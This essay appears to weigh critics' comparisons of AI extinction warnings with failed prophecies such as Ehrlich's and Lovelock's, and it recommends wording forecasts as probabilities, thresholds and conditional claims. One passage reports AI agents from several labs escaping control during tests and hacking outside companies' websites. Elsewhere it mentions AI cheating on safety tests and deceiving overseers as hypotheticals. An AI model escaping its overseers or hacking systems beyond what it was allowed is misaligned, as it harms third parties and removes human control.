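In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His list includes the population bomb, peak oil and the zombie apocalypse. He also mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, pointing out that Covid killed 7 million. But that is the official count, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly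 15 million deaths from the pandemic in its first two years alone, so the pundit was not far off. Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts was a real threat to whole societies even though it never happened. He evidently judges that danger by what the weapons can do, and people who fear AI are asking for its danger to be judged the same way.

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5 and disappointed people who expected a bigger leap, two White House officials said the forecasts had failed. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no single model had raced ahead of the others by improving itself. Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Neither mentioned Ehrlich, but they used a supposed failure the way other critics use his. Sacks was right that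 the companies were closer together than *AI 2027* had supposed. But it had described only stumbling agents for that summer and put rapid self-improvement in 2027, so the officials declared the failure about two years too early.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus accuses the loudest forecasters of giving AI companies free publicity and fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". The scorecards don't support that claim. Mock is more convincing when he says the forecasters treat politicians as predictable pieces in a game. They did not foresee that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, would fall out with Anthropic over its refusal to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

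Coxon's statement revived the comparison. On 11 September 2026, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* listed three quotations, from Coxon, Greta Thunberg and Ehrlich. The editorial board said it would worry about AI if it had not already heard countless predictions of doom.

Ehrlich did predict that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve, and he was wrong. The other two quotations are incomplete. The editorial first quotes Coxon as saying that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade", omitting the part about what its builders believe, though it quotes him correctly further down. Thunberg's original 2018 post attributed the warning to a top climate scientist. It said there were five years left to stop using fossil fuels, and gave no date for anyone's death. The editorial then quotes President Jimmy Carter's 1977 remark that "we could use up" the world's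 proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. Carter said this would happen if demand kept rising by 5% a year. The MIT team had done the same calculation for copper, and Carter's has been treated the same way.

Others made similar arguments that month. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) responds to the claim of a 10% chance of extinction by collecting failed prophecies of war. He quotes a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next one would wipe out European civilisation. European civilisation survived, but the next war killed tens of millions of Europeans, so this is an odd example of needless alarm. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that people who work in AI have mostly been wrong in their predictions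 and that their jobs make them less reliable. The State of AI Report's record, 48% right or 57% with half marks for partial hits, suggests that "mostly" is too strong, at least for people who agree to have their predictions graded.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) is gentler with Coxon than these writers. He rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030, but defends Coxon against smears about his career and values his account of what people inside the companies think. Some left-wing critics dismiss the whole subject of AI extinction as advertising. The audience at a book talk laughed when Wennerberg asked why opponents of data centres and people who fear extinction had so little to do with one another.

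### What the advocates answer

Alexander's main reply is that one old false alarm is almost no evidence about a new danger. The AI Futures Project responds to the comparison by behaving differently from Ehrlich. It publishes its probabilities, revises them in both directions and lists its own misses. When a critic found mistakes in the model behind *AI 2027*, the authors thanked him, paid him $500 and promised to fix most of them, although they rejected his main conclusion. According to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb*, Ehrlich responded to criticism in 2022 by saying "If I'm always wrong so is science", arguing that reviewers had always checked his work.

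Forecasters who admit their errors are easier to trust, but their forecasts may still be wrong. The best evidence for those forecasts is what AI systems have begun to do. Daveshap wrote in April 2025 that the six-month pause in AI development that campaigners had demanded two years earlier never came, and that "nothing bad happened either". He also saw no sign that AI was getting more dangerous.

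*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes several such signs from the summer of 2026. In late July OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a technology company. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki.

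Incidents such as an AI agent hacking a website undermine the claim that misbehaving AI is only a thought experiment. They show agents doing something their makers did not want. The catastrophe in *AI 2027*, in which AI exterminates humanity, requires such behavior, but it also requires much more. Ehrlich had similar evidence in the Indian drought of 1965, but he was wrong about how people would respond to it.

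### Sceptics' forecasts, and Simon's argument

Sceptics have also misjudged AI. In the summer of 2025 Marcus wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists and technologists "anywhere except in menial work", and that he could hardly name a field in which language models acted on their own. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI model in May 2026 disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, and AI systems have settled larger problems since. Marcus was describing the present, so this was not strictly a forecast, but in the same passage he also wrote that it "beggars belief" that all the weaknesses he had listed would be gone in 24 to 36 months, which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He may yet be right about that, because he listed a dozen weaknesses and needs only one to remain.

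Careful forecasters who had nothing against AI have also predicted too little progress. In 2021 a group of them predicted that the best AI would score about 13% on a set of hard mathematics problems by mid-2022. The actual score was 50%. Lifland wrote afterwards that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress, and he moved his median forecast for AGI ten years earlier.

Julian Simon's argument about human ingenuity favours the AI forecasters on capability, because they expect rapid progress from the same ingenuity that Ehrlich underrated. Sceptics who expected AI to run out of data, electricity or ideas were, like Ehrlich, predicting scarcity.

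Simon's argument counts against the AI forecasters only when they predict catastrophe, since the human ingenuity that advances AI might also keep it under control. That depends partly on how much time people have. Norman Borlaug had been breeding wheat for more than twenty years when India had its record harvest in 1968. In *AI 2027*, AI systems go from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing all humans in about a year, or about five years by its authors' slower estimate.

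## How to state a warning so that a missed date does not discredit it

If AI might go from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing everyone within a year, people who fear this have a reason to speak before they know which year it will be. Most of the dates they could name will be wrong, but they can word the warning so that a missed date discredits it much less.

### Probabilities instead of certainties

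Suppose a forecaster announces in January 2027 that superhuman AI will arrive in 2029. She probably thinks 2029 is only the most likely of several years. She could instead publish what she believes, as in this invented example.

| Arrival | Her forecast in January 2027 | Her forecast in January 2030, if nothing has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | – |
| 2028 | 10% | – |
| 2029 | 20% | – |
| 2030 | 15% | 25% |
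| 2031–35 | 20% | 33% |
| After 2035, or never | 25% | 42% |

The last column divides each remaining figure by 60%, the chance she had given to nothing happening before 2030.

If 2029 ends without superhuman AI, the flat prediction is false, but the distribution only becomes somewhat less credible. If a sceptic had put the chance of arrival by then at only 5%, a reader who began undecided between the two forecasts should now assign 39% to hers and 61% to the sceptic's. If superhuman AI still has not arrived by the end of 2035, and the sceptic had put the chance by that date at 20%, her share falls to 24%.

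Publishing the whole table also helps readers tell an honest revision from an evasion. Her median was 2030, and in January 2030 it moves to about 2034, which anyone could have worked out from the old table. A critic may still say that the date keeps getting later, like the climate catastrophes in Rode and Fischbeck's collection, which stayed about 20 years away. The chance of "after 2035, or never" has also risen from 25% to 42%, so she ought to sound less alarmed than before. If she doesn't, or if her median moves later than the arithmetic requires, she needs to explain what she has learned since 2027.

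Experiments mostly support including probabilities in warnings. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could either pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied by round and averaged 50%, so the sensible habit was to take the risk when paying cost 75 tokens and to pay when it cost 25. Some students saw the chance of a loss in each round, some saw only a recommendation, and some saw both. Recommendations alone were better at keeping students to the sensible habit. Probabilities were better at getting them to break it when they should, because recommendations to break it lost credibility after false alarms. Giving both captured most of the benefit of each, but explaining how the recommendation was worked out, without giving the probability, did little. People who warn of catastrophe are nearly always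 asking others to break a habit, which is the kind of advice where including a probability matters most.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested what happens when a forecast turns out wrong. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the official equally. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had read the certain announcement, even though the range was wrong too. The cautious announcement also used words such as "hopefully", so the experiment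 can't show how much of the benefit came from the range itself.

Only some kinds of hedging help. Lauren Howe and colleagues showed 1,174 Americans a scientific statement about sea-level rise (Stanford News, 2019). Adding a best and a worst case to the most likely figure made the statement more persuasive. According to *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, the benefit disappeared when the scientists also admitted that storm surges could do further, unpredictable damage. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, saying only that a figure was uncertain lowered trust in it more than giving a numerical range did. So a forecast of "10% by 2027 and 55% by 2030" should do better than "nobody knows, but it could be soon".

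The main drawback of a less confident warning is that it gets less attention. People tend to take confidence as a sign of expertise, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that confidence backfires once they can check how accurate the speaker was. That may take weeks for a claim about a vaccine, but a forecaster who confidently predicts a catastrophe in 20 years can pass for an expert for most of a career.

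### Small forecasts first

A forecaster who wants people to believe a large claim can start with small ones that can be checked soon. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster who can't average less than that has shown no skill.

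A short record is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives every event an 80% chance, but only 60% of such events happen. After five forecasts, there is a 34% chance that she has at least four right and looks as accurate as she claims. After 20, the chance that she has at least 16 right is only 5%. These figures assume that the forecasts are independent, which would not be true of 20 predictions about the same company's next model.

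A good record on small questions also may not carry over to large ones. Davidson and Kemp point out in *Climate catastrophe* that skilled forecasters are fairly accurate on narrow questions up to a year ahead, but no strong evidence shows that they beat guesswork over decades. Nobody knows whether they can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.0001%. A panel of such forecasters estimated about a 1% chance that climate change will help cause human extinction by 2100, and their short-term accuracy is little reason to trust that figure.

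The small forecasts are more useful if they are about steps in the larger argument. Someone who fears that AI will deceive the people overseeing it could forecast how often next year's systems will cheat in safety tests. If systems cheat less as they become more capable, that is evidence against the larger warning long before any catastrophe is due.

Building a track record takes time, and someone who expects a catastrophe within two years cannot spend those two years building one. Forecasters can also make their records look better by choosing easy questions. It helps if someone else picks the questions, or if several forecasters answer the same ones.

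### Thresholds instead of dates

People don't call a "very high" fire danger rating a false alarm when no forest burns. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* recommends treating volcano alerts the same way, as signs of raised risk rather than announcements of an eruption. An equivalent AI warning would name a capability and specify what should happen when a system reaches it. For example, if a system can help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer must guard it more closely. That rule is equally sound whether a system reaches that capability in 2027 or 2040.

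Somebody still has to decide whether a system has reached the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. The company knew how to respond, but it could not tell whether the model had reached the threshold. It was also testing its own product, and companies have a reason to find their products safe.

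The amount of computing used in training is easier to measure than capability, but it is a poorer guide to danger. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit group, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, because it said such models could threaten humanity's existence if badly misaligned. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Meta had already passed the lower figure with Llama 2, a model that anyone could download. The proposal did not include a prediction that these models would cause a disaster, but when systems cross a threshold and nothing happens, the people who set it look much as if they had predicted a disaster by a certain date and been wrong.

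A threshold can also turn back into a date. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how this happened. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Diplomats and scientists turned that into a temperature limit, then into a carbon budget, and then into the number of years before the budget runs out. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Headline writers announced that the world had 12 years left to avoid catastrophe, taking the early end of a range of 12 to 34 years and treating a diplomatic target as the point where catastrophe begins.

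### Conditional warnings and how to refute them

An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under 40 tonnes gives no date, and nobody accuses her of evasion. She can point to tests on the same kind of steel. Yudkowsky's warning about superhuman AI also gives a condition instead of a date, but nobody has been able to test anything much like such a system. Building one and living with it safely would refute him, but people who take the warning seriously don't want to run that test, so listeners reasonably ask for another test.

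The person giving the warning can list observations, short of disaster, that would make her less confident. She can also name a date by which she would reconsider. One AI safety advocate did this in early 2025, writing that if AI capable of overpowering humanity did not appear within ten years, it would be fair to say the movement had cried wolf. This deadline was for judging the movement's credibility and left the date of any catastrophe open.

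People cannot tell from a conditional warning how soon they need to act. A government that hears "never build this" does not know whether it needs a law this year or in 20 years, so other problems will seem more urgent.

### James Lovelock's admission

In 2009 the Ehrlichs conceded mistakes of tactics and timing but called their book too optimistic. James Lovelock later conceded much more. He was a British scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth and its life as one self-regulating system. According to Live Science's *'Gaia' Scientist Takes Back Climate Change Predictions*, he wrote in a 2006 newspaper column that "billions of us will die" before the end of the century and that the few breeding pairs left would live in the Arctic. According to a March 2011 report quoted in The Conversation, he thought it was too late to save the planet. On 23 April 2012, he told msnbc.com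 that he had been "alarmist" about climate change. Reason's *James Lovelock* quotes him as saying, "All right, I made a mistake." He thought admitting a mistake was easier for him, as an independent scientist, than for someone who might lose university or government funding.

Critics were using Lovelock's admission within hours. The headline of *Confession* (2012), on the conservative news site TheBlaze, added that he "Outs Others as Alarmists Too", because he had also named Al Gore and the author Tim Flannery. Theel (2012), in *Lovelock Gives Conservatives Another Occasion To Dodge Climate Science*, complained that conservative media were using one man's reversal to question the scientific consensus. Lovelock had never represented that consensus, and in 2009 the chairman of the IPCC had called his predictions "highly improbable".

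Lovelock's correction was also mistaken. He had changed his mind because surface temperatures had barely risen since 2000. Payne (2012), in *Climate change*, an article for Carbon Brief, replied that 12 years is too short to reveal a trend, and that the oceans, which take up more than 90% of the extra heat, had kept warming. Payne also quoted NASA scientists who expected warming to speed up within a few years, which it did. Lovelock's forecast was about the end of the century, so 12 years of slow warming could not have refuted it. He was too confident, on too little evidence, both when he made the forecast and when he withdrew it.

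Nobody seems to have measured whether the admission raised or lowered trust in climate science. It gave critics a new quotation, but they could already quote his prediction about breeding pairs in the Arctic, so keeping quiet would not have protected him. Most of the new damage came from his confessing on behalf of other people. He also said that humanity should still burn less fossil fuel, which TheBlaze left out of its headline. If he had said only what he himself had got wrong and what he still believed, his words would have been harder to use against others.

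The AI Futures Project publishes revised dates every few months, so no single change has to be an admission of error. Even so, several newspapers reported its January 2026 revision as a retreat. It may help to tell readers that revisions are normal. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes research by Flemming and colleagues in which readers tended to find tentative results less credible, but not after reading that results are often tentative. But the researchers had not varied how tentative the results were, so the cause remains unclear.

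### Measures worth having anyway

A warning does less harm if the measures it supports are useful even when the forecast is wrong. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and each measure in this invented table would certainly prevent it.

| Measure | Cost | Value if there is no catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better computer security, which also stops ordinary criminals | $10 billion | $8 billion | 0.2% |
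| An emergency stockpile with no other use | $10 billion | None | 1% |
| Closing an entire industry | $300 billion | None | 30% |

The first measure makes sense even to someone who thinks the forecaster is almost certainly wrong. The last makes sense only if she is fairly reliable, so a missed date weakens the case for it most. People should also ask whether they could undo a measure. A government can sell a stockpile, but it cannot give back the years people lost or undo the sterilizations that Indian men underwent under pressure in 1976.

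A date makes drastic measures more dangerous because it gives people a reason to adopt them without debate. Davidson and Kemp warn of what Kemp calls the "stomp reflex", in which leaders respond to a threat by taking emergency powers. These powers often work badly and tend to outlast the emergency. Fear of nuclear war, for instance, led the United States to create a lasting system of official secrecy. Asayama and colleagues fear that others could use the language of climate emergency to justify authoritarian rule or solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight away.

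### Why people still set deadlines

Some warnings have real deadlines. Programmers had to correct two-digit years in old software before 1 January 2000, and they mostly did. Because little went wrong that night, many people remember the effort as a panic.

Climate deadlines are more arbitrary, but they do prompt people to act. *Three Years to Safeguard Our Climate* (*Nature*, 2017) said the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising beyond 2020, or even stayed level. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) noted that the essay's targets had just come due and asked, "Now what?" By then campaigners had moved on to the 12-year deadline, which Wagner and Samaras called "both entirely wrong, and oh so right" in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*.

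An essay in the magazine Asterisk that is hostile to this style of campaigning says the deadline misrepresented the IPCC but hit activists "like a cortisol shot", and concedes that the activism "arguably" worked. Joe Biden endorsed the 1.5°C target soon after becoming president in 2021, and his government later subsidised solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars. We can't know what would have happened without the deadline, but it led to school strikes around the world and probably had some effect on politicians.

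Asayama and colleagues accept that a deadline creates urgency, but they argue that politicians under pressure will be tempted to extend it, for example by letting the temperature pass 1.5°C and promising to bring it down later. Politicians could also use solar geoengineering to hold the temperature steady while emissions continue, leaving later generations to remove the carbon from the air. A deadline also suggests that disaster will strike suddenly once it passes, although most of the damage from warming will probably be gradual or intermittent. If the year comes without a sudden disaster, people may become cynical about the science. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to say openly that the 2030 deadline was not credible.

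Their article is a commentary and does not measure any loss of trust. The closest measured case is Iben Browning's failed earthquake prediction. It supports their concern about cynicism but does not show that the climate movement would have achieved more without naming a date.

### Being honest and being effective

Stephen Schneider, who joined Ehrlich in offering Simon the 15 bets, thought hard about this choice. American news reports blamed the greenhouse effect for the hot, dry summer of 1988, often with little scientific explanation. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, Schneider (1988) welcomed the attention but feared that scientists would lose their credibility if the next summer was cold and wet. He described a "double ethical bind" in which scientists should tell the public all their doubts, but those who want to prevent harm also need media coverage, and a 20-second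 television clip is too short to include those doubts.

His own solution was to state the forecast as a probability, using a metaphor short enough for television. He compared a region's summer weather to the roll of a die with 120 faces, some of which the greenhouse effect changes from cold to hot. If 40 faces were hot before and 60 are hot now, a cool summer will still come up half the time, so a single summer neither refutes nor proves the warning.

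Schneider discussed this conflict again in a 1989 magazine interview. He said that scientists had to offer "scary scenarios" and make "little mention of any doubts", that each must find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and that he hoped this meant being both. Critics usually quoted the beginning and left out the end. In a physics newsletter in 1996, Julian Simon misquoted him as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Simon told the editor after publication that the quotation was false. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about a system that forces scientists to choose between effectiveness and honesty. His stated hope of being both supports him, although "we have to offer up scary scenarios" is easy to read as acceptance. He also advised scientists to back up each short statement with longer articles and books that set out the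 doubts. That helps readers who look for them, but it did not prevent critics from quoting him selectively.

Davidson and Kemp defend talking about the worst cases. They distinguish "doomists", who think catastrophe is close and unavoidable, from "risk realists", who think it is possible but preventable. They cite a 2015 review which found that frightening messages change attitudes and behaviour in most circumstances, and found none where they backfired. Common Dreams (2022) quotes another paper led by Kemp that credits the idea of nuclear winter with boosting disarmament efforts after 1983. Nuclear winter was the theory that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun after a nuclear war. It predicted a terrible outcome if such a war happened but gave no date, so the decades since without one have not discredited it.

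Scientists can also err by saying too little. RealClimate describes a "reverse double ethical bind", in which scientists play down the worst cases because they believe people need hope before they will act. Others keep quiet for fear of ridicule. Suppose ten experts each see a 10% chance of a different, independent disaster. If they all wait to speak until a disaster is more likely than not, there is a 65% chance that at least one arrives without warning. If they all speak now, about nine will look foolish, though less so if they said 10% at the time.

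### Advice for people who warn about AI

In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said that there was a "crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. An advocate then asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had already failed. None of the replies qualified, though the request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic. Yudkowsky's failed 1999 forecast comes close, but the danger it described was nanotechnology, not AI. Many of the replies pointed to calls for regulation or caution, which are not predictions. Critics often mention OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2, for example, but the company was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not human extinction.

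The same advocate recommended that people who give dates stress how unsure they are, present strict rules as precautions against something that might happen, and spend less effort working out exact dates. A plan for superhuman AI in 2027 would look much like a plan for 2028, so a government can prepare for an early arrival without anyone claiming to know the year.

Some readers disagreed. One argued that politicians do not act on hedged language, and that only technical people would hold a failed forecast against the movement. He put the chance of disaster at about 90% and was willing to look foolish if he was wrong. He may be right about what gets politicians' attention, but he was wrong about who would hold failed forecasts against the movement. In August 2025, before most of the dates had arrived, two White House officials announced that the forecasts had failed.

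In 2026 Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris included a probability and a deadline in their warnings, roughly as recommended here. Wennerberg complained that they sounded too casual or too dry, and the headline featured Jacob Coxon, who gave no probability.
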